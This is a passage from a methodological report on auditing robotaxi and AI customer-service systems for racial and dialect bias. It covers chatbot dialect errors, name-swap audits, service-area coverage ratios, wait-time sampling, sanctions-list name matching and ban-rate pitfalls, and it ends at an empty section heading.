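Dialect may be a more important signal than the name, because a customer might never tell a chatbot their name but always writes in some dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, and used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five varieties of English, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also removed capitals and punctuation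 and added typing errors, which gave them 720 prompts including the standard English versions. They entered each prompt by hand and recorded whether Rufus gave a wrong answer or seemed unsure.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. A large share of the errors came from product questions that omitted the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do. Rufus was wrong in 25 of 36 such cases (69 per cent), typically because it searched for other products instead of answering. When the question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus was wrong in 6 of 108 cases (6 per cent).

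Some of those 36 prompts repeat a question with different punctuation and spelling, so they are weaker evidence than 36 separate questions would be. But the difference is far too large to dismiss, and the cause is specific enough for Amazon to fix. The main doubt is whether the prompts resemble what people write, since the program adds grammatical features by rule. Harvey and colleagues also caution that their results show bias against text in a dialect, which is not quite the same as bias against the people who speak it.

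In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), real people used AI agents to complete set tasks. The agents' success rate was lower for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English, by nearly 12 percentage points among participants aged 35 to 54 and by 19 points among those aged 55 and over. The dialect difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The participants were not matched pairs, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap, but the study avoids the problem of artificial text. Together, the two studies make a fairly strong case for testing any booking agent in several dialects before relying on it.

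Recent name-swap audits have found much less discrimination. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on invented files in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each file appeared under six names, which signalled a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Across 7,909 decisions, the clearest effects were in hiring, but they were small, at 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation of a model's repeated scores for the same file. Unexpectedly, white men's names got the lowest hiring scores.

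*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes another test in the same three fields, by Vohra and Ravikiran. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did.

None of these name-swap results comes from customer service, so they are only a rough guide to how a complaints agent would behave. Morla and colleagues also cite Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring gaps in simple prompts but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail. An auditor should therefore test the agent that customers use, with all its instructions and data, and not just the underlying model. If testing that agent is too slow, a copy may help. Harvey and colleagues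 built a copy of Rufus from another company's model and what were said to be Rufus's hidden instructions. It agreed with the real Rufus more than 90 per cent of the time on whether to express uncertainty. They could not use it to check accuracy, because it had no access to Amazon's product pages.

Random variation can look like bias in these audits. A model may score the same file 70 on one run and 73 on the next. If an auditor scores a file once under each of six names, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will usually be larger than the gap between two runs under one name, even if the names have no effect, because six draws spread more widely than two. Morla and colleagues calculated that it will be 2.25 times as large on average if the variation follows a normal curve. In an earlier draft, they had found a ratio of about 2.4 and taken it for substantial bias. They now compare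 six scores under different names with six under the same name. They also planted a large bias to confirm that their method would find it, and any audit that reports no gap would do well to do the same.

For a robotaxi company's complaints agent, the outcomes to record are mostly practical. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) includes a simulated complaint from a disabled rider who says a driver discriminated against him and asks for a refund, though the paper is not a fairness audit. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, offered a $50 credit and a reply within five business days, but refused to refund the fare because the ride had been completed. An auditor could send the same complaint under different names and in different dialects, then compare the refunds, the credits and how often the agent passed the case to a person. Politeness would be a misleading measure, since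 this agent agreed that the rider had suffered discrimination and still refused the refund.

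## Testing where an automated service operates and how long riders wait

Name swaps cannot detect a gap in the service area, so a researcher has to compare the people who live inside the boundary with those who live outside it. The simplest measure is a coverage ratio, the share of one group that lives inside the service area divided by the share of another group that does.

### Computing a coverage ratio

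The first step is to save the operator's service map and record the date. News reports are a poor substitute because they can disagree about the service area. When Waymo opened in Dallas in February 2026, Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in Dallas* (2026) listed South Dallas among the districts Waymo would serve. The Dallas Observer, describing the coverage map on Waymo's website, put the southern edge at the Bishop Arts District. South Dallas is a historically Black area, so someone relying on the Observer's account could conclude that Waymo had left it out.

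The map should show where the public can ride, which may be a much smaller area than where the company is allowed to operate. In August 2026, California's regulators finished approving Waymo for the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California down to the Mexican border. The company said it would expand into these places gradually, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Employees may also be able to ride in a larger area than the public. In December 2022, Waymo's employees could ride throughout San Francisco, while the public could ride only in "a large portion of the city" (Waymo, 2022).

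The next step is to lay the boundary over census tracts, which are districts of roughly 4,000 people for which the Census Bureau publishes residents' race. Where the boundary cuts through a tract, smaller census blocks show how many of its residents live inside. The share of group $g$ inside the area, and the ratio between two groups, are then

$$C_g=\frac{\sum_i s_i P_{ig}}{\sum_i P_{ig}},\qquad R=\frac{C_{\text{Black}}}{C_{\text{white}}}$$

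where $P_{ig}$ is the number of residents of group $g$ in tract $i$ and $s_i$ is the share of the tract's residents who live inside the boundary. An invented city with four districts shows the calculation:

| District | Black residents | White residents | Share inside the service area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 20,000 | 60,000 | 100% |
| Northside | 10,000 | 60,000 | 100% |
| Southside | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
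| Outer suburbs | 20,000 | 70,000 | 0% |

The service area covers 40,000 of the 100,000 Black residents (40 per cent) and 122,000 of the 200,000 white residents (61 per cent). The ratio of the Black coverage rate to the white coverage rate is 0.66.

An operator draws one service area around one starting point, and in a segregated city almost any area will favour some group. This is a bigger concern here than sampling error. A researcher can check for it by drawing a thousand other areas of the same size that also contain the city centre. If 400 of them have a ratio of 0.66 or lower, the gap is probably a side effect of starting downtown, but if only five do, the operator's choice of boundary needs explaining.

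Counting homes also overstates how many trips the service can carry, since both ends of a trip have to be inside the service area. If 60 per cent of a group's homes and 50 per cent of its workplaces are inside, the service could carry from 10 to 50 per cent of the group's commutes. The Census Bureau's counts of commuters between home and work districts can narrow that range, though they don't break down each route's commuters by race.

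The ratio describes a district's residents, but the people there who would use a robotaxi may differ considerably from their neighbours. Hyland and Ahmed (2023), in *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility*, simulated the benefits of robotaxis for individual workers and then averaged them by census tract. Anyone who used the tract averages to infer which workers gained most would have got the direction wrong for both age and income. The risk of such an error is smaller for race in a city where most tracts are nearly all Black or nearly all white, and larger where tracts are mixed.

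The ratio also gives everyone outside the boundary equal weight, although being left out affects some people more than others. *Analyzing Access to Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) Locations in California* (2026) found that areas with gaps in DMV office coverage were, if anything, slightly whiter and richer. It cautions that the burden of a visit would depend on things its maps left out, such as whether people own a car or can take a weekday morning off. For robotaxis, a second ratio that counts only households without a car would better reflect need.

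### The benchmark decides the answer

The same map of the invented city can show either a large disadvantage or a small advantage for Black residents. Suppose the outer suburbs are too sparsely populated for any taxi service to do well, and people there and in the Southside take few ride-hail trips.

| Comparison | Black residents inside | White residents inside | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole city | 40% | 61% | 0.66 |
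| Dense districts only | 50% | 94% | 0.53 |
| Districts with similar ride-hail demand | 57% | 51% | 1.11 |

Leaving out the suburbs makes the ratio worse, because the whole-city figure included many white residents who were also outside the boundary. The third row compares residents of districts with similar demand. Everyone in the two busy districts is inside the boundary, but only 14 per cent of Black residents and 2.5 per cent of white residents in the two quiet ones are. Half the city's people live in each kind of district, so averaging the two gives 57 per cent for Black residents and 51 per cent for white residents. This result doesn't show the Southside's exclusion, because the calculation treats low demand as a sufficient reason for it.

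Ride-hail coverage is the benchmark for judging what automation changed. Lyft's trips in Los Angeles County reached tracts holding 99.8 per cent of the population, so the ride-hail ratio there was close to 1. If the same were true in the invented city, the robotaxis' ratio of 0.66 would show a gap that ride-hail did not have. A driverless service needs a boundary its software can handle, whereas a human driver can go almost anywhere. If removing the driver ended cancellations but created that boundary, the gap would have moved from cancellations to service area.

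But ride-hail isn't a neutral standard. *Spatial equity implications and neighborhood indicators of ridehailing trip frequency*, a study of Phoenix, concludes that ride-hailing has probably widened disparities in access there. It is fairer to count only places where a ride-hail car usually arrives within, say, ten minutes.

### Amazon's same-day delivery map

The best-known precedent for this kind of analysis is *Amazon Doesn't Consider the Race of Its Customers. Should It?*, by the Bloomberg journalists David Ingold and Spencer Soper. Published in April 2016, it compared the area of Amazon's free same-day delivery with census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible neighbourhood, a coverage ratio of about 0.5. In Boston, the same-day area included the districts surrounding Roxbury, a mostly Black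 neighbourhood, but not Roxbury itself.

Amazon said that race played no part and that it had chosen postcodes by criteria such as the number of subscribers to its Prime programme and the distance to a warehouse. After the report and the criticism that followed, it extended the service to Roxbury and said it would do the same for the Bronx and Chicago's South Side.

Distance is a weak explanation for Roxbury's lack of same-day delivery, since Amazon already served the districts around it. The number of Prime members might explain the decision, and an analyst who adjusted for it might have found no racial gap. But same-day delivery was a benefit of Prime, so people in Roxbury had less reason to join than people across the boundary, and the poorer service may have caused part of the low membership.

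### When to adjust for demand or income

Robotaxi operators use a similar criterion. *Waymo Won't Go Where Americans Need It Most. But Why?* reports that Waymo told Motor1 it was focusing on areas with existing demand for ride-hailing and had no plans for rural service. That is a normal business reason, but ride-hail demand partly reflects how drivers treated people. If drivers avoided a district for years, its residents learned not to open the app, and the trip counts are low. Adjusting for those counts then removes from the estimate the effect of the old discrimination, which is part of what the test was meant to find.

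A sensible rule is to adjust only for causes that discrimination could not have influenced and that affect whether the service can work. Road type often qualifies. If the software cannot yet handle unpaved roads, it makes sense to compare only districts with paved roads. Adjusting for population density is reasonable too, since cars in sparse districts drive further between passengers. For demand, a researcher can predict trips from population, jobs and car ownership instead of using past ride-hail trips. In the invented city, this forecast might put the Southside among the busy districts, and the ratio would fall back to 0.53.

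The company chose where to put its depots, so distance from a depot is not just a physical limit. If it put every depot on the Northside, adjusting for distance would use that choice to excuse where the company drew its service boundary.

The unadjusted ratio measures how the burden falls on each group, which is the first half of a disparate-impact claim. Adjusting for income shows whether Black districts do worse than white districts of similar income. If the gap disappears after adjustment, the company may be selecting for wealth, but Black residents are still outside the service boundary. Whether selecting for wealth is justified is a separate question. Both ratios are worth publishing, with the unadjusted one first.

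*Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) shows how a service area can exclude Black districts even when its planners give little thought to race. It models an operator that chooses which roads to serve and how much fleet time to pay for, subject to limits on service quality and on the risk of each route. The model takes estimates of passenger demand as an input. If those estimates are too low for Black districts, the optimal network will leave out more of them.

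Waymo's and Tesla's launch areas in Houston suggest that neither safety nor demand requires one particular service area. In February 2026 Waymo started with about 25 square miles that included downtown, Montrose and the Heights, which the company called the "right size for us to begin our offering", according to Axios' *Waymo introduces autonomous rides in Houston* (2026). Two months later Tesla started with about 24 square miles of suburbs to the north-west. Axios could not establish why Tesla preferred the suburbs, and the company did not answer its questions, according to *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). Because the two companies started in such different places, neither can easily defend its boundary by saying it had to start there.

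### The case that robotaxis improve access

Waymo argues that driverless cars could help the people whom transport serves worst. *How Autonomous Driving Could Progress Mobility Equity*, on the company's website, cites a University of Texas at Austin estimate that up to 4.5 million people in 52 American cities live in "transit deserts", where residents need more transport than they have. Most have low incomes and belong to minorities. Robotaxis could take them to the nearest station. *From the road* (2026), which announces that Waymo has opened to everyone in Dallas, quotes the head of Epilepsy Foundation Texas on independent travel for people whose medical conditions limit their driving, a benefit that a coverage ratio by race would not measure.

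A researcher can easily test the claim about transit deserts by overlaying the tracts that the Texas group identified on the service map and computing the share of their residents who live inside the service area. The claim is in some tension with the rule about existing ride-hail demand, because people who are short of transport and money may take few ride-hail trips. Motor1 describes a small service that was started to meet a need rather than to follow ride-hail demand. In Grand Rapids, a Minnesota town of about 11,000 people, eight autonomous vehicles have made more than 40,000 trips since 2022, with average waits of 7 to 11 minutes. This shows that people will use such a service where ride-hail barely exists, but not that a company could make money from a driverless version, because state law requires a licensed driver on board.

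*Steering Autonomous Vehicles Toward Equity* (2023) modelled how driverless ride-hail would affect access to jobs and public amenities in Atlanta and Los Angeles. In its model, the effect depends on fares and on how much riders can spend, so a district can be inside the service boundary and still gain little.

### Following the boundary over time

A launch map can be out of date within months. Tesla's Houston service area grew from 24 square miles to roughly 250 by late October 2026, according to Lambert's comparison. Waymo's Nashville area grew from 60 square miles in April 2026 (Vital City, *Methodology — Waymo in America*, 2026) to about 80 (Williams, *Waymo service expands to Green Hills, among other areas*). In San Diego, Waymo admitted its first public riders on 1 September (ABC 10 News San Diego, *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday*, 2026), and by 17 November it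 had expanded the area by 80 per cent, adding La Jolla, Clairemont and University City (The Korea Daily, *Waymo San Diego*, 2026).

Suppose that after a year the operator in the invented city extends service to all of the Southside. Coverage rises to 80 per cent of Black residents and 65 per cent of white residents, and the ratio of Black to white coverage goes from 0.66 to 1.23. A critic who cited the launch map would then be wrong about current coverage, but the operator could not fairly ignore the first year. Average coverage over the first two years was 60 per cent for Black residents and 63 per cent for white residents, so the early exclusion had nearly evened out.

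Averages like these require saving a map about once a month. A researcher can also use the maps to test each expansion more sharply. The realistic candidates for an expansion are the tracts just outside the existing boundary, so the researcher can compare the ones the company added with the ones it passed over. News reports are a poor guide to the pattern because reporters mention places that readers know, such as Green Hills and La Jolla, which are both wealthy.

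No one appears to have published a coverage ratio for Waymo, Zoox or Tesla by early December 2026. Existing claims about coverage are based on looking at maps. Moulds argues in *How Do Self-Driving Vehicles Like Waymo Impact Urban Mobility* that Waymo served Santa Monica, Beverly Hills and Century City but did not operate in South and East Los Angeles, where many people on low incomes live. The evidence is a coverage map beside a poverty map. The paper also counts the Inland Empire among the neglected areas, though it lies in the counties east of Los Angeles and would be an odd place for a new service in the city to start.

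The newest dated sources in the paper are from October 2024, and the boundary has since moved. In October 2026 Waymo extended its Los Angeles service area down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance, according to Lambert. *Waymo Expands Into South Bay* (2026) describes the same expansion. These additions don't resolve the complaint, since Manhattan Beach is one of the richest towns in the county, and they may have lowered the coverage ratio. An analyst could work out in an afternoon how much of South and East Los Angeles, if any, is still outside the service area by comparing the current boundary with a table of census tracts.

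### Sampling waits inside the area

People inside the boundary may still wait much longer in some districts than in others. Ride-hail and robotaxi apps usually show an estimated wait before the rider books, so a researcher can collect these estimates without taking a driver's time or sending a car anywhere.

Hughes and MacKenzie (2016), in *Transportation network company wait times in Greater Seattle*, examined whether waits for UberX varied with the income and race of a neighbourhood's residents. They collected nearly a million wait-time quotes over two months in the summer of 2015, according to the University of Washington (2016). Waits averaged less than four minutes downtown and were under ten minutes in most neighbourhoods.

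After adjusting for the density of homes and jobs, they found that waits were 2.3 per cent longer for each extra $10,000 of average income. Riders in a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would wait about 12 per cent longer, which adds roughly 40 seconds to a six-minute wait. In neighbourhoods with more minority residents, waits were longer at some times of day and shorter at others, and the average effect was near zero. MacKenzie called this "good news" but added that it was only one way to measure access.

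He had good reason to be careful, because he also worked on the Seattle audit with Ge and colleagues, in which UberX drivers took longer to reach Black testers. The two results are compatible because a quoted wait depends on where the cars are, not on what a driver does after seeing the rider's name. With robotaxis, no driver reacts to the name, so quotes should capture more of the actual wait.

Finding no disparity in one city is not enough to rule it out in others. *Does ridesourcing respond to unplanned rail disruptions?* (2022) cites a study of Atlanta in which estimated UberX waits had no significant correlation with race or income, but the quoted waits in Chicago described earlier were much longer on the Far South Side.

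To test a robotaxi service, the researcher should choose pickup points at random in proportion to population, and times at random across the week, including nights. At each point and time, the researcher requests quotes from the robotaxi app and a ride-hail app within the same minute, and records "no cars available" as a result. Each group's average wait should weight each tract by the number of group members who live there.

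If waits vary with a standard deviation of four minutes, detecting a difference of one minute with 80 per cent power takes

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.842)^2\times 4^2}{1^2}\approx 251$$

quotes from each kind of district, so 252 to be safe. Quotes from neighbouring streets a minute apart depend on the same few cars and count for less than two independent ones, so the researcher should spread them out. It is also worth booking a small share of the trips in each kind of district, because an app that promises five minutes everywhere and keeps the promise only downtown would pass a test based on quotes alone.

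### Where the empty cars wait

Ride-hail cars start out with a "natural" spread across a city because drivers set off from their homes, according to Streetsblog California (2026). Robotaxis lack this spread because they have no drivers. How long riders wait for one depends largely on whether, after each drop-off, the operator leaves the car there, moves it to where the operator expects the next request, or sends it to charge. These are the three options in the title of *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026).

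If empty cars are scattered at random with $\lambda$ cars per square mile, the average straight-line distance to the nearest one is $1/(2\sqrt{\lambda})$ miles. With one car per square mile, that is half a mile, or two minutes at 15 miles an hour. In a district with a quarter of that density, the average distance is one mile and the wait is four minutes. Some people there will give up and get a ride from a friend. If the software forecasts demand from completed trips, it won't count them and will send even fewer cars there.

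A fleet can treat places unequally even without a forecast of this kind. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulated driverless fleets in Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco and found that trips starting in certain zones repeatedly had worse delays than others, and that the gap grew as demand rose. These delays arise from how the software coordinates cars, which is a separate mechanism from repositioning.

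The time of day can help distinguish a shortage of cars from the operator's choices about where to put them. On a busy Friday evening, nearly every car has a passenger, and long waits may reflect where the last passengers got out. At four in the morning, most cars are idle, and the operator can choose where to leave them. A racial gap in quoted wait times that is widest in the quiet hours therefore points to repositioning or the location of depots. If the gap appears only at busy times, a shortage of cars is the more likely cause.

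### The freeway suspension

California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on its freeways took effect on 11 November 2026, and the company also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and an incident involving highway patrol vehicles followed the next day. The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety".

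That is about as strong a justification as a rule can have, but the burden still falls mainly on riders who live further out. In California the cars cannot use the freeways when empty either, so they may take longer to pick up riders in outlying districts.

A researcher could measure this by comparing the quoted wait plus travel time before and after the suspension for a fixed list of trips from randomly chosen homes to places such as hospitals and the city centre. Subtracting the change in ride-hail times over the same weeks removes the effect of traffic. Suppose robotaxi trips from the outer suburbs went from 25 minutes to 40 while ride-hail trips went from 25 to 26. The suspension then added 14 minutes. If both services went from 12 minutes to 13 in the inner districts, the suspension added nothing there.

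The racial effect of the suspension depends on where Black and white residents live. In the invented city, 20 per cent of Black residents and 35 per cent of white residents live in the outer suburbs. If the service reached all of them and everyone travelled equally often, the suspension would add an average of 2.8 minutes to each trip for Black residents and 4.9 minutes for white residents. In a city where high rents had pushed Black residents to the outer suburbs, Black residents would have the larger average increase.

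Phoenix and Miami are better places for this test than California. The incidents that led to the ban happened on California freeways, so it was not prompted by anything about the roads or riders in Phoenix or Miami. In Austin, riders can decline the robotaxi and take a driver who uses the freeway, so the effect there should be smaller. Dallas, Denver and Las Vegas already had only city-street service, so any change in their times during the same weeks must have another cause.

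The comparison needs quotes from before 11 November, which few people outside the companies are likely to have saved. But California's restriction lasts only until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem, so a researcher who starts collecting quotes now can run the same test in reverse when the cars return to the freeway.

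## Testing who can open an account and who loses one

Someone can live in the service area, with cars available nearby, and still be unable to ride because the company won't give them an account. Nasser Mohamed, a San Francisco physician and LGBT rights activist born in Qatar, could not book a Waymo for about two years.

### The case of Nasser Mohamed

Mohamed registered in early November 2023, according to *An app banned an LGBTQ+ activist as a “terrorist”* (Villarreal, 2026). The app showed him error messages instead of cars. In court papers quoted in Ferrannini's *Gay SF doctor sues Waymo for AI-based discrimination*, he said Waymo's support staff told him they had been unable to verify his information but gave no specific reason, and closed the ticket when he suggested discrimination. Friends at the company then told him that his name had set off an identity check, according to KQED's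 *Waymo, Alphabet Sued for Bias After AI Allegedly Mislabels SF Doctor*.

He sued Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 November 2025. His complaint alleged that Alphabet's software compares users' names with a sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). He said his name was not on the list, but the software had wrongly matched it to similar Muslim and Middle Eastern names that were. He claimed violations of California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars businesses from discriminating, and the state's law on unfair business practices. He asked for damages and an order barring Waymo from matching names without human review. Waymo denied discriminating and disputed the claims.

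Mohamed dropped the suit after Waymo created a process for users to ask a person to review their ban, according to Villarreal, whose article draws on reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle. Mohamed made the first request. It reached a reviewer within a week, who confirmed that he was not on the list.

Because he dropped the suit, no court decided why Waymo had refused him. The sanctions-list explanation comes from Mohamed and from employees he did not name in public. The best evidence for it is the review, since there would have been little reason to check him against the list if something else had blocked his account. The kind of software that made the mistake is less clear. The complaint calls it AI, but a much simpler program could make the same error. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that he didn't know what Waymo was doing,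 but that relying on simple name matching would be "inexcusable" when much better methods exist.

Zoox approved Mohamed at once. That suggests a robotaxi company can operate in San Francisco without refusing him an account, though it doesn't show whether Zoox matches names more carefully or skips that check at sign-up.

### How name matching goes wrong

Sanctions screening programs score how similar two names are and flag any pair above a threshold, because a listed person could get past an exact-match check by changing one letter. One simple method counts the letters added, removed or replaced to turn one name into the other, then divides by the length of the longer name.

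| Compared with "Mohamed" | Letters changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamad | 1 | 86% |
| Hamed | 2 | 71% |
| Muhammad | 3 | 63% |

Muhammad is another spelling of the same name, but it scores lower than Hamed, which is a different name. With this method, any threshold low enough to catch Muhammad will also catch Hamed. Better programs compare sounds or use tables of known spellings, but they also need a threshold.

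The government leaves that decision to the user. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, a public tool for checking names, lets users set the threshold with a slider, and OFAC declines to recommend a setting. It also warns that using the tool does not limit legal liability. A company may face a penalty for serving a listed person but usually loses only a few fares by turning away an innocent customer, so it has good reason to set the threshold low.

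False matches cluster in some naming traditions for three reasons. First, the list contains far more names from some parts of the world than from others. Second, Arabic names have many spellings in the Latin alphabet, and each extra spelling on the list is another chance for a stranger to match. One entry on OFAC's list, for a man born in Lebanon in 1970, gives his name as both Mohamad Khawaja and Muhammad Khawajah. Third, OFAC's tool compares single parts of names as well as whole ones, so a very common name can match many entries. In principle, a doctor with the surname Mohamed could match a listed man whose first name is Mohamad.

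Suppose 100,000 people from each of two groups apply for accounts, and the false-match rate is 0.01 per cent in one group and 0.5 per cent in the other. The company wrongly bars 10 people from the first group and 500 from the second. If one of the 200,000 applicants is on the list and the software catches him, 510 of the 511 people it flags are innocent, yet the company could truthfully report that its screening is more than 99.7 per cent accurate overall.

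This affects whether the company can justify the rule. It must keep out people under sanctions, but it could do so with much less harm. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case, checking all 511 would take about 85 hours. A date of birth would settle most cases even faster, since the sanctions list often includes one. In a February 2026 filing reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Waymo told California's regulator that it does not collect riders' ages, partly to protect their privacy. It could keep that policy for nearly everyone and ask for a date of birth only from people whose names match.

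Human review can cut the time a falsely matched person spends without an account from two years to a week. The gap in false matches remains, because the software still flags 500 people in one group and 10 in the other. Researchers should therefore measure both how many people the software flags and how long they stay barred.

### Why to score names before opening accounts

By the formula used earlier for cancellations, a name-swap test of account opening would need more than 3,300 applications, about 1,660 from each group, to detect a difference between false-match rates of 0.5 and 0.01 per cent. A pilot with 100 names from the more affected group would have about a 61 per cent chance of finding no false matches.

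Opening that many accounts would also break the rules. In its October terms of service, Waymo (2023) allowed one account per person, tied to a Google account, and prohibited using the service to gather information for litigation. Automated fraud checks might close the test accounts anyway, as happened in Boston. Submitting thousands of invented identities to a sanctions check would probably also raise suspicion.

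The sanctions list is free to download. A researcher can take 100,000 real names from each group, perhaps from public voter files, run them through several common matching programs, and calculate each group's false-match rate at every threshold. This test takes hours and denies nobody an account. The researcher can also deliberately misspell names from the list and count how many each program still catches. If two programs catch the same share of listed people, but one has a false-match rate of 0.5 per cent and the other 0.05 per cent, the higher rate is hard to defend.

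The offline test shows what matching programs do but not which program or threshold a given company uses. To test a particular company, the researcher can recruit a few dozen volunteers without accounts and have them apply under their real names. Half should have names that score high against the list, and the rest should come from the same communities but have names that score low. If the company accepts nearly all the low scorers and refuses most of the high scorers, name similarity is the likely cause, because ethnicity is the same in both halves. The researcher should tell volunteers before they apply that a refusal could be slow to undo.

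They should also apply to Uber and Lyft, to show whether ride-hail has the same gap. Even if only the robotaxi company refuses the high scorers, relocation seems unlikely, because a sanctions check has little to do with whether a car has a driver.

### Age checks in the car

Age checks are more closely connected to the absence of a driver. Under California's rules for driverless services, "no one under 18 may travel unaccompanied", according to Daily Journal's *Complaint alleges Waymo illegally transported minors in driverless vehicles*. Waymo requires riders travelling alone to be 18 or over, except in the Phoenix area, where 14- to 17-year-olds can have an account linked to a parent's.

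For a long time Waymo relied mostly on people's word about their age. In the February filing it said that account holders had to confirm they were adults, that it reviewed violations, and that it could not reliably check the age of every rider. By then the New York Times and the San Francisco Chronicle had found parents routinely sending teenagers across town alone in Waymo's cars. In March 2026 branches of the Service Employees International Union filed a complaint asking the regulator to decide whether Waymo had reasonable safeguards, including age verification, according to SEIU 1021's *California Gig Workers Union files complaint against Waymo*.

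That spring, adults began reporting that Waymo had mistaken them for children. A support worker asked Nicholas Fleischhauer, a 35-year-old engineer who had wet hair and a backpack, to verify his age about five minutes into a ride in San Francisco, according to *Waymo Is Trying to Crack Down on Solo Kids in Driverless Cars*. In Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo*, a woman answers two questions from what sounds like a human agent and continues her trip, apparently without showing identification. Waymo said it sometimes contacts riders to verify their age and would keep working to make its system more accurate, according to *Waymo is carding some riders. It's a new form of flattery* (2026).

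These cases show that the checks sometimes stop adults, but not how often, or whether women or members of some racial groups face more checks. People also tend to share such stories when they find them flattering, so the published cases may leave out riders who found the experience humiliating.

Waymo did not explain how it picks riders to question. If software estimates age from a face, even a modest bias can have a large effect. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of four years and the system flags anyone who appears to be under 18. Among 25-year-olds whose estimated ages are right on average, it will flag 4 per cent. If the software underestimates the ages of another group of 25-year-olds by three years on average, it will flag 16 per cent of them. Raising the cut-off to 21, to catch more teenagers, would increase the two rates to 16 and 40 per cent. If the software overestimates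 a group's ages, teenagers in that group would more often ride alone undetected.

A researcher can measure these errors by photographing adults of known age in a parked car, by day and by night, and running the pictures through several age-estimation programs. Comparing people of the same true age matters because one group of riders may be younger than another. Testing on real trips is much more expensive. If Waymo questioned 2 per cent of riders in one group and 1 per cent in another, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 solo rides by each group.

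Human drivers made similar guesses. One Los Angeles mother told the New York Times that Uber and Lyft drivers tended to cancel when they discovered her children were minors. In its 2016 plan for keeping out unaccompanied minors, also in SEIU's exhibits, Uber told drivers they could ask a passenger's age and cancel the trip. If robotaxi companies now question young-looking adults whom drivers used to turn away, part of the burden has moved from matching riders with cars to the ride itself. For an adult, answering a question is better than losing the ride, but having the account suspended is much worse.

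Asking everyone for identification would end the guessing and help adults who look young, but it would shut out adults without documents. Uber opposed such a rule in 2016, citing a 2006 estimate by the Brennan Center for Justice that as many as 11 per cent of American citizens had no government photo identification. Those citizens were more likely to be old, poor or from a minority. Uber had a business interest in the argument, and the estimate is old, but the reasoning is sound. A sensible compromise is to ask for proof only when there is some reason for doubt, and to accept several kinds.

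### Cameras, police and bans

A taxi driver who dislikes a passenger's behaviour can end the trip, but Waymo can also permanently ban the rider from its service. Waymo (2026) states in its privacy policy that it records video inside the car during trips and may disclose information to the police. Under its January 2026 passenger safety plan, support staff who see or hear of possible criminal behaviour by a rider will end the trip, call 911 and review the case for a possible ban.

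*Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) reports that Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police about two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking alcohol and firing toy guns from it. Many drivers would also have called the police. The harder cases involve a toy, a medical emergency or an argument that a remote worker could interpret in more than one way. A mistaken call can expose the rider to an armed officer, so a test should count police calls separately from fees and suspensions.

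Waymo sets exact amounts for some penalties. A rider who reports their own mess during the ride pays $50, and one who doesn't pays $100 for a first violation. After that, the fee can rise to the full cost of cleaning, and the rider's account may be negatively affected. For damage, Waymo sets the amount "in Waymo's sole discretion". It reserves the right to suspend or end anyone's access at any time, without notice.

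Waymo's 2023 terms required each rider to promise that the company had never suspended or removed them, so opening a new account after a ban would break the rules. The terms also sent most disputes to individual arbitration and barred class actions. Arbitration seldom produces a public ruling, so it is hard for outsiders to notice when many people have the same complaint.

### Why raw ban rates mislead

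The obvious test is to compare the share of Black and white riders whom the company bans. But a group's ban rate depends on three things:

$$b=c\times d\times s$$

Here $c$ is the share of riders who break a rule, $d$ is the chance that the company finds out, and $s$ is the chance that it then bans them.

Suppose each group has 100,000 riders and 2 per cent of them smoke in the car. The company detects 10 per cent of the smokers in group A and 20 per cent in group B, and it bans half of those it catches. It will ban 100 people from group A and 200 from group B, although both groups smoked at the same rate and reviewers treated them the same way. Detection rates could differ simply because staff look at the cabin camera whenever someone calls support, in which case riders who need more help will also get more scrutiny. Riders who travel late at night may also get more scrutiny.

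Equal ban rates can be just as misleading. If 3 per cent of group A and 2 per cent of group B break a rule, and the company catches a fifth of the offenders in each group, reviewers see 0.6 per cent of group A and 0.4 per cent of group B. If they ban 40 per cent of the offenders they see from group A and 60 per cent of those from group B, both groups have a ban rate of 0.24 per cent, even though reviewers are 50 per cent more likely to ban an offender from group B.

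The formula also leaves out people whom the company bans for something they didn't do. This could happen fairly easily under Waymo's 2023 terms. If a rider didn't report damage and a later rider did, Waymo could hold the earlier rider responsible unless it found that someone else had caused the damage. The later rider doesn't see who sat there before, so such a report is less open to racial bias than a driver's complaint. But the reviewer who decides whom to believe sees the earlier rider in the camera footage.

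### Testing the reviewers

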